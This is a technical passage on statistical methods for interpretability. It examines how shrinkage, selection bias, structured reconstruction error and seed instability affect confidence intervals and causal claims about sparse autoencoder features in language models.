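Researchers can treat one activation vector $x$ as a regression on the feature directions, as before, with its $n$ coordinates as the observations. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) sets up the problem in the same way, as a sparse non-negative combination of directions plus a small error. If $D$ is the decoder matrix, with the directions as its columns, the corrected activations are

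$$f^{d} = f + M D^\top (x - b - D f)$$

If only one feature is active and there is no noise, the reconstruction error is $(a - f)d$. With $M = I$, the formula adds the error's projection onto $d$, which is $a - f$, to $f$ and returns the true coefficient $a$ exactly. This holds whatever caused the error in $f$, whether the L1 penalty, regression dilution or a badly trained encoder.

With several active features, $M = I$ is no longer enough. In an exact lasso solution, the reconstruction error has a projection of $\lambda/2$ onto every active direction, so the correction adds $\lambda/2$ to every active feature. That is right only if the directions are perpendicular, as the earlier examples with $\lambda = 0.8$ show:

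| Active features | Error of the lasso | Error after adding 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | −0.4 | 0 |
| Two with cosine 0.5 | −0.267 each | +0.133 each |
| Two with cosine −0.5 | −0.8 each | −0.4 each |
| Two perpendicular, and one between them with cosine 0.6 to each | −0.571 outer, +0.286 middle | −0.171 outer, +0.686 middle |

For the pair with cosine 0.5, the correction overshoots by 0.133 because it also adds half of the other feature's shortfall of 0.267 to each activation. In the last row, the middle feature's activation was already too high, and the correction raises it further.

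Using the inverse Gram matrix of the active features as $M$ corrects every row. For the pair, it adds 0.267 to each feature. This is the previous section's refit without the reset of negative values, so it has the same weaknesses when the encoder activates the wrong features. It also violates the requirement that $M$ not depend on the outcome, because the outcome here, $x$, determines which features are active. An $M$ computed from the whole dictionary meets this requirement but cannot be exact for every combination of active features.

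The corrected activations are no longer sparse. Suppose only one feature is present, with a true coefficient of 1 and an activation of 0.6, and its direction has a cosine of 0.5 with that of an absent feature. With $M = I$, the absent feature gets a corrected activation of $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. Researchers would therefore correct only the few features under study and leave the rest of the reconstruction unchanged. This takes little compute, because $M$ depends only on the dictionary and can be computed once. Correcting one feature on one token then takes a single dot product with the reconstruction error.

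### Too many active features

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. With 16,384 features, $\sqrt{n}/\log m$ is $48/9.7$, or about 5, and the number of active features should be much smaller than that. Real autoencoders far exceed this limit, as the table shows for three models. The two right-hand columns give weaker limits from later theory. All the limits leave out constants, so only their orders of magnitude matter.

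| Autoencoder | Active features per token | $\sqrt{n}/\log m$ | $n/(\log m)^2$ | $n/\log m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, 2,048 features | 13–81 | 3 | 9 | 67 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 features | about 50–100 | 5 | 24 | 237 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 16,384 features | 1,455 | 6 | 38 | 369 |

In their 2015 paper, Javanmard and Montanari raise the limit to $n/(\log m)^2$ for Gaussian predictors with a known covariance. They observe that the older proof assumes the worst case, in which the signs of the lasso's errors all match those of the entries of $MX^\top X - I$. For the Gemma dictionary, any $M$ that preserves each feature's own coefficient must let errors in other features leak into it, typically by at least 0.019 per unit of error. If 100 active features each fall short by 0.4, the bias is about 0.08 when the signs are random. When the signs all agree, it is 0.77, which is larger than the original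 shortfall. Errors from the L1 penalty mostly have the same sign, so cancellation depends on the overlaps between feature directions. If features that occur together also tend to point in similar directions, much of the bias will remain.

*De-Biasing The Lasso With Degrees-of-Freedom Adjustment* (Bellec and Zhang, 2019) requires only that $k \log(m/k)/n$ be close to zero when the predictors are Gaussian with a known covariance. For 100 active features in Gemma 2 2B, this quantity is 0.22. With this many active features, the standard correction can be too small, so Bellec and Zhang divide it by $1 - \nu/n$, where $\nu$ is the number of predictors that the lasso selected. This makes sense for randomly chosen directions, because their accidental overlaps raise the average shortfall above $\lambda/2$ by about the same factor. The adjustment enlarges the correction by 4.5% for 100 active features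 in Gemma 2 2B, but by 68% for the autoencoder in the clinical-triage study. For perpendicular directions, the unadjusted correction is already exact, so the adjustment would overshoot.

These weaker limits do not apply to a decoder, because they require the rows of the design to be independent Gaussian draws. The rows of $D$ correspond to the coordinates of the activation vector, and training shaped all of them together. The 2013 paper by Javanmard and Montanari has a theorem that covers any fixed design, including a learned dictionary. But for 100 active features in the Gemma example, the theorem's bound on the remaining bias is more than 130 times the noise, even with the best possible $M$.

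*Confidence Intervals for High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2015) proves that when the covariance of the predictors is unknown and more than roughly $\sqrt{n}/\log m$ coefficients are non-zero, no method can construct the shortest possible interval unless the number of non-zero coefficients is known. According to the review *Statistical Inference and Large-scale Multiple Testing for High-dimensional Regression Models* (2023), a known covariance raises this limit to about $n/\log m$. Knowing $D$ exactly does not help in the same way, since $D^\top D$ has no inverse and the dictionary is not a sample from a population with a better-behaved covariance. *Stability of a Generalized Debiased Lasso with Applications to Resampling-Based Variable Selection* (Liu, 2026) considers the case where $n$, $m$ and $k$ grow in proportion, which resembles an autoencoder with many active features. It is still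 an open problem whether the estimates in this case follow a Gaussian distribution when the predictors are correlated and not Gaussian.

### The reconstruction error is not noise

The interval treats whatever the dictionary cannot explain as random noise spread evenly over all coordinates. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* tested how random this error is on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by fitting linear functions of the activation vector on 150,000 tokens and evaluating them on another 97,000. Depending on the autoencoder, these functions predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, and between 70% and 95% of the variance of its squared length. The predictable part was smaller in autoencoders with more features or more active features per token.

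Shrinkage does not explain this pattern. The autoencoders used JumpReLU or TopK with no penalty on magnitude, and a separate check found that the linear functions were not mainly undoing shrinkage. A more likely explanation is that the autoencoders fail to learn large groups of directions.

Structured error can make the interval miss the true coefficient. Suppose the dictionary lacks a concept that is present at strength 2 and whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the feature under study. The corrected activation with $M = I$ is then too high by 0.6. If the missing concept is the only source of error, the estimated noise per coordinate is about $2/\sqrt{2304} = 0.042$, so the interval extends only 0.08 on either side. The interval is too narrow because the noise estimate treats an error that lies in one direction as if it were spread evenly over 2,304 coordinates. In a model of this size,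 the interval misses the true coefficient whenever the cosine between such an error and the feature exceeds 0.041.

Errors in the learned directions cause the same problem. If a feature has a true coefficient of 10 and its learned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true direction, an error of length 3.1 remains orthogonal to the learned direction. This error grows with the coefficient, so the two are not independent.

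Near-duplicate features make the confidence intervals wider but not wrong. When two features have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the correction amplifies the noise about sevenfold to separate them. For this reason, *Inference on penalized fits*, a guide to the statistical software package skein, advises against using the debiased lasso when predictors are highly correlated.

The encoder is not a lasso solver, but this matters less. The theory holds for any starting estimate whose total error is small, and a researcher who wants the exact lasso solution can compute it for the learned directions. Without an exact solution, though, the correction no longer adds $\lambda/2$. In the earlier example, the encoder subtracts 0.32 from both features of a pair with cosine 0.5. When both are active, the correction with $M = I$ adds 0.48 to each, which is 0.16 too much.

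### Intervals for learned encoders

A confidence interval for a single feature activation therefore has no theoretical guarantee yet, and nobody appears to have tried the debiased lasso on the activations of a language model's autoencoder. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) quantifies a different uncertainty, which is whether a feature is present. Its encoder computes a probability $r$ that the feature is present, with variance $r(1-r)$. A researcher could use this to see that a feature may be absent, but not to get a range for its strength.

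The closest precedents come from medical imaging. *High-Dimensional Confidence Regions in Sparse MRI* (Hoppe, Krahmer and colleagues, 2024) constructs a confidence interval for every pixel of one image from one set of measurements, much as a researcher would for every feature of one activation vector. The theory relies on the measurements being a random selection of the image's frequencies, and a trained decoder lacks this randomness. Even with random measurements, *With or Without Replacement?* (2024) reports that the bias term is often too large to ignore at realistic problem sizes, particularly in MRI.

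Hoppe, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification for learned ISTA*, extended the method to a neural network trained to estimate sparse coefficients. The network imitates 16 steps of an iterative lasso solver, so it is more powerful than the one-step encoder of a sparse autoencoder. In their tests there were 1,000 coefficients, about 100 of them non-zero. They corrected the network's output with $M = I$ and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true value, averaging over 500 draws of the noise:

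| Measurement matrix | Observations | Coverage, non-zero coefficients | Coverage, all coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 600 | 90.0% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian | 800 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Hadamard (a structured matrix) | 600 | 84.3% | 97.5% |
| Hadamard | 800 | 90.9% | 98.5% |

The limit $\sqrt{n}/\log m$ is about 4 in these tests, so 100 non-zero coefficients violate it as badly as a typical autoencoder does. The intervals still worked fairly well, so breaking the condition does not make an interval useless. But the setting was much easier. There were fewer than two coefficients per observation, compared with seven for the Gemma autoencoder, the noise was Gaussian with a known $\sigma$, and the network had trained on the true coefficients. The coverage for all coefficients also overstates how well the intervals performed, because 90% of the coefficients were zero.

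Researchers could run a similar test on a real dictionary by taking the active features from real tokens, assigning them known strengths, adding reconstruction errors from other tokens, and counting how often the intervals contain those strengths. Poor coverage would rule the intervals out, but good coverage would only be encouraging, because the test assumes that the learned directions are the right ones.

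### Regressing behaviour on features across prompts

The debiased lasso is better suited to a regression in which each of $N$ prompts is one observation, the predictors are the feature activations on that prompt, and the outcome is something the model does, such as the difference between its scores for two answers. A researcher can increase $N$ by collecting more prompts, whereas the number of dimensions in a model is fixed. With 16,384 features, $\sqrt{N}/\log m$ is about 33 for 100,000 prompts and 103 for a million. If only a handful of features matter for the behaviour, the sparsity condition can plausibly be met.

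*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this type of regression without debiasing. It trains an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama 2 7B, then fits an L1-penalised classifier for each attribute and keeps the features whose weights exceed a cutoff. The penalty shrinks those weights, so the cutoff may exclude features that matter. Debiased estimates would also have confidence intervals. skein provides a version of the debiased lasso for yes-or-no outcomes, which would also suit a behaviour such as refusal.

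Recent theory relaxes other conditions that model data would violate. In *Debiasing the Lasso under Weaker Tail Assumptions*, Voltarelli and Oliveira (2026) standardise every predictor by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This lets them prove that the intervals work when large values are more common than in Gaussian data and when the size of the noise depends on the predictors. One of their two methods also allows small departures from a linear relationship. But the limit on non-zero coefficients falls to $N^{1/2 - 1/q - 1/r}/\log m$, where $q$ and $r$ are larger if extreme values are rarer. With $q = r = 20$, the limit for 100,000 prompts drops from 33 to about 10.

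Rare features make even these conditions hard to meet. The theory requires the average fourth power of each standardised predictor to stay bounded. For a rare feature that is either on or off, this average is roughly one divided by the feature's frequency, or 10,000 for a feature active on one prompt in 10,000. Among 100,000 prompts, such a feature would be active on only about ten, too few to estimate its coefficient well.

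The observations must also be independent, which tokens from the same text are not. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking one token per prompt. Otherwise, they need methods for dependent data, such as the debiased lasso for time series in *Confidence intervals for parameters in high-dimensional sparse vector autoregression* (2020). According to that paper, the nodewise regressions, one for each predictor, take the most computation. A researcher interested in one feature needs to run only one of these regressions, instead of 16,384.

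This use of the debiased lasso corrects the shrinkage of the regression coefficients but not that of the activations. With proportional shrinkage, the estimated slope is still too steep, as shown earlier, so even a valid confidence interval is centred on the wrong value. Researchers who want the effect per unit of the true coefficient still have to correct the activations before the regression.

### Graphs of related features

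The nodewise lasso is also useful by itself for mapping how features relate to one another. A researcher records feature activations on many tokens, regresses each feature on all the others with a lasso, and connects two features in a graph if each has a non-zero coefficient in the other's regression. Unlike a map of correlations, this graph need not connect two features that correlate only because both follow a third, since the regressions account for the third. It also differs from a map of cosines between decoder directions, because features can occur together even if their decoder directions are not similar.

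False connections are the main danger. A dictionary of 131,072 features has about 8.6 billion pairs, so a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce about 8,600 false connections. Researchers can repeat the procedure on different samples of tokens, keep the connections that recur, and compare their number with the number found after shuffling each feature's activations separately. Recurring connections are not necessarily meaningful, since they can also arise when the dictionary splits one concept into several features. Near-duplicate features can keep a connection from recurring, because the lasso may select one copy in one sample and another in the next.

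Debiasing could add a confidence interval to each connection, and Javanmard and Montanari point to existing versions of the method for Gaussian graphical models. In those models, a missing connection means that two variables are independent given all the others. Feature activations are zero on most tokens and therefore far from Gaussian, so a missing connection between two features means only that the regressions found no linear association between them.

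The encoder computes the activations of two connected features from the same vector in a single step, so their connection is also not evidence that one activates the other. Any association between them comes from the text, earlier layers or the autoencoder.

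## Testing features that were chosen from the same data

A researcher who tests thousands of features and reports those with the largest effects will usually overestimate those effects, even if every activation is exactly right. Because researchers can run a language model again on new text, the simplest of several statistical remedies is to choose features on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. But this doesn't test whether a feature would reappear if the autoencoder were trained from a different random seed, and many features do not.

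### Three choices that precede the test

Three selections come before any reported effect of a feature. The encoder determines which features are active on each input. The researcher chooses a few features to study, perhaps because they correlate with a behaviour, because ablating them changed the output or because their descriptions looked relevant. Someone also chooses the autoencoder, including its layer, number of features, penalty and the random seed for its starting weights.

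Refitting does not correct for the encoder's selection of features, the researcher's choice of the most impressive ones, or the choice of autoencoder. The debiased lasso can in principle correct for the encoder's selection, but not for the other two choices.

Choosing a layer can bias a test in the same way as choosing a feature. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns that if researchers pick the layer where a pilot intervention had the largest effect, they bias the later test of whether the intervention is specific to the concept.

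### The bias from picking winners

Suppose 1,000 features have no effect on a behaviour, and a researcher measures each one's average ablation effect with a standard error of 0.1. About 95% of the estimates will lie between −0.2 and 0.2, but the largest will be about 0.32 on average. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around 0.32 runs from 0.12 to 0.52, so the feature appears to have a clear effect. With 16,384 features, the largest estimate would be about 0.40 on average.

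Economists call this the winner's curse, first documented in auctions for oil leases. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines it in leaderboards that rank language models. The top model's score is too high on average, even if every model takes the test once on held-out tasks, because ranking by score selects for luck as well as ability. Interpretability has the same problem. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that many findings in the field are based on small sets of examples and suggests that statisticians develop methods for testing thousands of components at once.

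Shrinkage makes effects look too small and picking winners makes them look too large, but the two errors generally do not cancel because they depend on different things. The winner's bias depends on the number of candidates and the standard error, so four times as many prompts would halve it, from 0.32 to 0.16. Shrinkage depends on the penalty and the overlap between features, so more prompts do not reduce it.

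The two errors are also largest for different features. A feature with no effect has nothing for shrinkage to reduce, so all of its 0.32 is overestimate. Feature A from the earlier example has a true effect of 3 but a measured effect of 1.8, and with a standard error of 0.1, chance could add only a few tenths.

Correcting only the shrinkage can make the winner's bias worse. If the response is linear, raising an activation from 0.6 to its true value of 1 multiplies both the measured effect and its standard error by 1.67. If all 1,000 features in the example needed that correction, the largest estimate would rise from 0.32 to 0.54, even though the true effects are zero.

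### Splitting the data

The most direct remedy is to choose features on some of the prompts and estimate their effects on the rest. The noise in the remaining prompts is independent of the choice, so the top feature among the 1,000 would have an average estimated effect of zero there. Ordinary confidence intervals are then valid however the researcher chose the features, even by reading examples and following a hunch. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (2014) says it is clear, at least conceptually, how splitting handles such choices, but much less clear how debiasing could.

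Splitting the data in half makes intervals about 1.4 times as wide and the choice of features less reliable. A researcher who keeps several features also has to account for how many there are, because with ten independent 95% intervals there is a 40% chance that at least one misses the true value. The two halves must also be independent, so tokens from the same text, or variants of the same template, belong in the same half.

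*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* uses 7,063 prompts to choose candidate features and a separate 1,755 to measure the effects of interventions. It draws the prompts from eleven tasks and divides them further by answer and length so that these differences are not mistaken for effects of a feature.

Data fission is an alternative to data splitting when there are few observations. It adds random noise to each observation to produce two independent versions, one for choosing and one for estimating, so the observations don't have to be divided. *Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models* (2026) compares the two methods in simulations with 200 subjects and 500 predictors, using a neural network to select the predictors. In the idealised versions of both methods, 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, and fission's were generally shorter. Unlike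 splitting, fission requires a good model of the noise.

### Intervals that allow for every possible choice

Researchers can also use all the data both to choose and to test features, if they widen the intervals enough to remain valid whichever feature they choose. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends it as one option for researchers who scan many components of a model and report the best. With 1,000 candidate features, a 95% interval extends 4.06 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The interval around 0.32 would then run from −0.09 to 0.73 and correctly include zero.

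Regression makes the problem harder because a predictor's coefficient depends on which other predictors are in the model. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) therefore treats the coefficient of one predictor in two different models as two different quantities. With $p$ predictors, there are up to $p\,2^{p-1}$ such quantities. The paper's method, PoSI, replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier that makes all the intervals valid at once. The guarantee holds after any selection, including informal, unrecorded judgements, and it does not require the chosen model to be correct.

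The required width depends on how the predictors overlap. Berk and colleagues show that as $p$ increases, the multiplier can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{\log p}$ or as fast as $\sqrt{p}$. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) gives an upper rate of $0.866\sqrt{p}$, which would be 111 standard errors for 16,384 features. The multiplier can be much smaller if the researcher considers only models with few predictors. It is also difficult to compute exactly, and Berk and colleagues' simulations were accurate only up to about 20 predictors.

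An experiment that ablates one feature at a time does not need this protection. The effect of ablating a feature does not depend on which other features the researcher reports, so 16,384 features give only 16,384 effects to estimate. With a Bonferroni correction, each interval extends 4.67 standard errors either side of the estimate, making it 2.4 times as wide as an ordinary one. PoSI is more relevant to researchers who regress a behaviour on a selected group of features. Even then, Berk and colleagues interpret the coefficients only as associations.

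### Conditioning on the selection

If the selection rule is known, a researcher can calculate how it distorts the estimate. Suppose a study reports a score only if it is above 2. Without a real effect, the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it is above 2 with probability 0.023 and at least 2.2 with probability 0.014. This means that 61% of the scores reported without a real effect are at least 2.2. The correct one-sided p-value for a reported score of 2.2 is therefore 0.61, rather than the 0.014 it would be if every score were reported.

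| Observed score | Ordinary p-value | p-value given a score above 2 | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% interval given a score above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.014 | 0.61 | 0.2 to 4.2 | −16 to 3.7 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.0014 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.6 to 6.0 |

The correction barely changes a score of 4 but makes a score of 2.2 almost uninformative, because even a very negative true mean would occasionally produce a score just above 2, and the report would include only those occasions.

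Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, apply this reasoning to the lasso. Let $y$ be the outcome, with normal noise, and let $M$ be the set of selected predictors. With the loss used here, the lasso selects $M$ with a given set of signs if two conditions hold:

1. The entries of $(X_M^\top X_M)^{-1}(X_M^\top y - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\text{signs})$, which are the selected coefficients, have those signs.
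2. The residual's projection onto every excluded predictor lies between $-\lambda/2$ and $\lambda/2$.

For a fixed $M$ and fixed signs, both conditions are linear inequalities in $y$, so together they have the form $Ay \le b$. With a single predictor $x$ of length 1 and a positive coefficient, they reduce to $x \cdot y > \lambda/2$, a cutoff like the one in the table. In general, the refitted coefficient follows a normal distribution restricted to a range whose limits depend only on the part of $y$ that is independent of the coefficient.

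In an example with diabetes data, the lasso selected four predictors. For the strong ones, the conditional intervals were about as wide as ordinary intervals, while PoSI intervals were 1.36 times as wide and data-splitting intervals were about 1.4 times as wide. One blood measurement was significant by the ordinary interval but not by any of the three valid methods.

The method accounts only for the selection rule used in the calculation. If a researcher also drops selected features because their descriptions look odd, the inequalities no longer describe the selection. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) lists as an advantage of PoSI that it works with any selection procedure, including a lasso with a penalty tuned on the data.

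The same approach could in principle provide the confidence intervals that refitted activations lack. A ReLU encoder activates a feature exactly when a linear function of $x$ is positive, so linear inequalities also describe which features are active. But the theory requires normal noise with a known covariance, and the reconstruction error does not meet that requirement.

### False discovery rates and knockoffs

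Avoiding even one false result may be too strict a goal for a researcher who wants a list of promising features. The researcher can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among those selected. At a rate of 10%, a list of 100 features should contain no more than about ten false ones on average. The estimated effects of the selected features will still be too high on average, because a feature is more likely to be selected when chance raises its estimate.

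Knockoffs are one way to control this rate. For each feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the outcome beyond what the real features explain. A regression then includes both the real features and the copies, and the researcher computes

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its copy. ($W$ is no longer the encoder's weights.) If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with $W_j \le -t$ therefore indicates how many false ones have $W_j \ge t$. The researcher selects the features above the lowest $t$ at which

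$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

where $q$ is the target rate.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to an autoencoder with 32,768 features for Pythia-70m. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and the outcome was whether each sentence was positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and set $q$ to 0.1. The procedure selected 129 of them. By the formula, at most 11 features had a $W_j$ at least as far below zero as the cutoff was above it.

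Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The result supports the first claim better than the second, because knockoffs limit false discoveries but not missed ones. Two near-duplicate features could both carry this information, yet neither would add anything once the other was in the regression. The paper also treats strongly negative values of $W_j$ as a sign that a feature is misleading, but the procedure relies on irrelevant features having negative values by chance.

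The guarantee also requires the copies to follow the right joint distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the features, but feature activations cannot be negative and are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar chose the 512 most active features without using the sentiment labels, so the choice did not bias the test. However, it excluded rare features and would also tend to exclude weak ones that an L1 penalty had shrunk. The paper reports only one accuracy, 77.4%, measured on the sentences used to train the classifier.

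### Multiple tests on text from an experiment

In *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) controls the probability of making $k$ or more false discoveries. The method uses random reweightings of the data to estimate how large the $k$-th largest test statistic would be by chance, so it accounts for correlations between features. One application uses data from an earlier experiment in which participants saw one of two versions of a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police. The versions differed in whether the writer had read an article on the subject before or after joining. Participants then explained in their own words why they thought the writer had joined.

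Carlson ran the 1,033 answers through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of 12,005 Gemma Scope features were active anywhere in each answer. With $k = 1$ and an error rate of 5%, two features differed between the groups, by 13.2 and 13.4 percentage points, and both responded to references to articles. With $k = 5$, the test yielded 11 discoveries. The probability that five or more are false should be below 5%, but up to four could be false without violating the guarantee.

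That guarantee is for large samples. The proof requires $(\log pn)^5/n$ to approach zero, where $p$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of answers, but here it is about 1,100. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the error rate may still be close to 5%. Carlson's analysis also ignores the strength of activations, which he considers poorly understood. Shrinkage could therefore affect the results only by turning features off, and the Gemma Scope autoencoders have no L1 penalty. He suggests that researchers publicly register their choice of autoencoder before they analyse the data.

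### What the null hypothesis is about

Neither study tests whether a feature affects a language model's output. Enkhbayar's null hypothesis is that a feature has no association with the sentiment label once the other features are known, and he acknowledges that rejecting it does not establish causal importance. Carlson uses features to measure how a tweet affected what people wrote, and can test that causal effect because the experimenters assigned the tweets at random.

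*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives an example of the difference. It selects features of Gemma 2 9B by their association with the correct answer and controls the false discovery rate. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. This example was chosen after the main analysis, so the overall results are better evidence. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, a linear probe predicted the right sign for only 17% to 35% of the ablations with a nonzero effect, while gradients did so for 91% to 97%.

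The paper proves that better statistics cannot solve this problem. Observed activations vary only in certain directions, and an intervention may push the model in a different direction. Two models could therefore respond identically to every observed activation but differently to the intervention.

Researchers can still apply false discovery control to causal effects if they compute the p-values from interventions. They would ablate each candidate on many prompts, test whether its average effect is zero, and correct for the number of candidates. The tests are correlated because all the ablations use the same prompts, so the correction must be valid for correlated tests.

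### Features that change with the training seed

All of these methods treat the autoencoder as fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of 32,768 features were shared for Pythia-160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

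A feature can have a convincing description and still not reappear in another autoencoder. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. Its best match in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 and responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all Gemma Scope autoencoders started from the same seed, so similarities among them may partly reflect shared starting weights.

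In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than the shares Paulo and Belrose found, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

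| Design | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The designs that avoid shrinkage therefore reconstruct better but depend more on the seed. Paulo and Belrose also found autoencoders with an L1 penalty more stable across seeds. But a stable feature can still be inaccurate. If merging two concepts that often occur together lowers the penalty, it does so with every seed, so the merged feature will reappear reliably.

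More training helps only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on up to 10 billion tokens, and about 8% of the features were still unstable. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. The autoencoders trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well, but only 47% of features from those with an L1 penalty and 29% from those with BatchTopK had a close match in the reference. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found reproducible features.

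Training choices can improve reproducibility. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with suitable design choices. This score is the average correlation between matched features, not the share of features that match. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on squared weights to TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70m, and the share of live features that matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the version they used for steering, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive, and they suspect a smaller autoencoder would give much of the same benefit.

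Jedryszek and Crook's steering results show how easily selection can affect a comparison. Steering succeeded in 6.3% of trials with the unpenalised autoencoder and 13.0% with the penalised one. But they excluded 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised autoencoder because those features had no valid description. If steering had failed on all of them, the penalised autoencoder's success rate would have been 8.0%.

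Unstable features may matter little individually. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable features' lower frequency, but removing the unstable features still affected reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. The unstable features also occupied similar subspaces in every run, so different seeds may produce different sets of directions for the same region of activation space.

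If adding a particular vector to the activations makes a model decline to answer, the vector has that effect even if no other autoencoder contains it. But a claim that the model has "the" feature for uncertainty, or that this feature accounts for 30% of a behaviour, depends on how the autoencoder divides up the activations. To test such a claim, a researcher can train several autoencoders with different seeds, repeat the whole selection procedure in each and report all the results. Reporting only the best result would introduce selection bias again. If five autoencoders differ only by chance, the best result is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high.

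### Why fresh prompts are usually enough, and when they are not

Researchers can run a language model on new prompts at any time, so they can use all the existing prompts to choose features. They then fix the features, the size of the intervention and the outcome measure, and run the test on new prompts. This gives the same guarantee as splitting the data, without giving up any of the original prompts. Methods such as PoSI are suited to data that are hard to collect, as in a finished clinical trial, where researchers cannot easily add more patients.

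Testing on new prompts also takes little compute, because only the chosen features need testing. If the first stage ablated 1,000 features on 500 prompts, it took 500,000 runs, whereas testing the best 20 on 4,500 new prompts takes 90,000. With nine times as many prompts, the standard error falls from 0.1 to 0.033. A Bonferroni correction for 20 features then gives intervals of ±0.10, compared with ±0.41 for all 1,000 features on the original prompts.

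The new prompts are no longer fresh data once the researcher uses them to make a choice. If the researcher ranks the 20 features again by their effects on the new prompts and reports only the top one with an ordinary interval, the winner's bias returns, though it is smaller. Correcting for all 20 features avoids this.

When no suitable new prompts exist, splitting the data, data fission or intervals that allow for the selection are more useful. In the clinical-triage study by Basu and colleagues, for example, new cases would have needed reliable judgements of whether they contained a hazard. New prompts from the same template are easy to produce, but they show only that the effect holds for that template.

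Fresh prompts also repeat every systematic error, including shrinkage, so testing more of them would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

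## What a causal claim about a feature should report

Researchers who make a causal claim about a feature should state the estimand, which is the quantity they set out to estimate. Shrinkage makes a measured effect too small only if the estimand is the effect of removing the whole feature, so readers need to know the estimand to tell whether a result needs correcting. Researchers also can't infer the effect of an intervention from accurate activations alone.

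### Specifying the estimand

"Removing feature A makes the model less likely to refuse" could describe many different experiments. Let $H$ be the model's activations at one layer for every token of a prompt, $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention makes to them, and $F$ a model output, such as the log-probability of a refusal. The average effect over prompts is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(H + \Delta(H)) - F(H)\big]$$

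To define this number precisely, a researcher has to specify the edit and its size, the tokens it applies to, the prompts, the output, and whether the edited activation keeps the reconstruction error.

Zero-ablation gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of subtracting $f\,d$, but the estimate is biased if a researcher presents it as the effect of subtracting the full $a\,d$. A researcher who runs an ordinary ablation can accurately write "we subtracted the activation that the encoder computed", but "we removed the feature" may be inaccurate.

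Studies also differ in the tokens at which they ablate features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen) ablates features at every token except the first. Hoang and colleagues ablated their sets of features only at the last token of the prompt. Ablating a feature that is active only on earlier tokens could have a large effect in the first design but would have none in the second.

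A study should report how much a feature's effect varies between prompts as well as its mean, because an average can hide large differences. In another experiment, Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. On a task about cities and countries, they had enough data for 10,632 features across three autoencoders. Removing a feature changed the scores in a consistent direction across prompts for only 25 of them.

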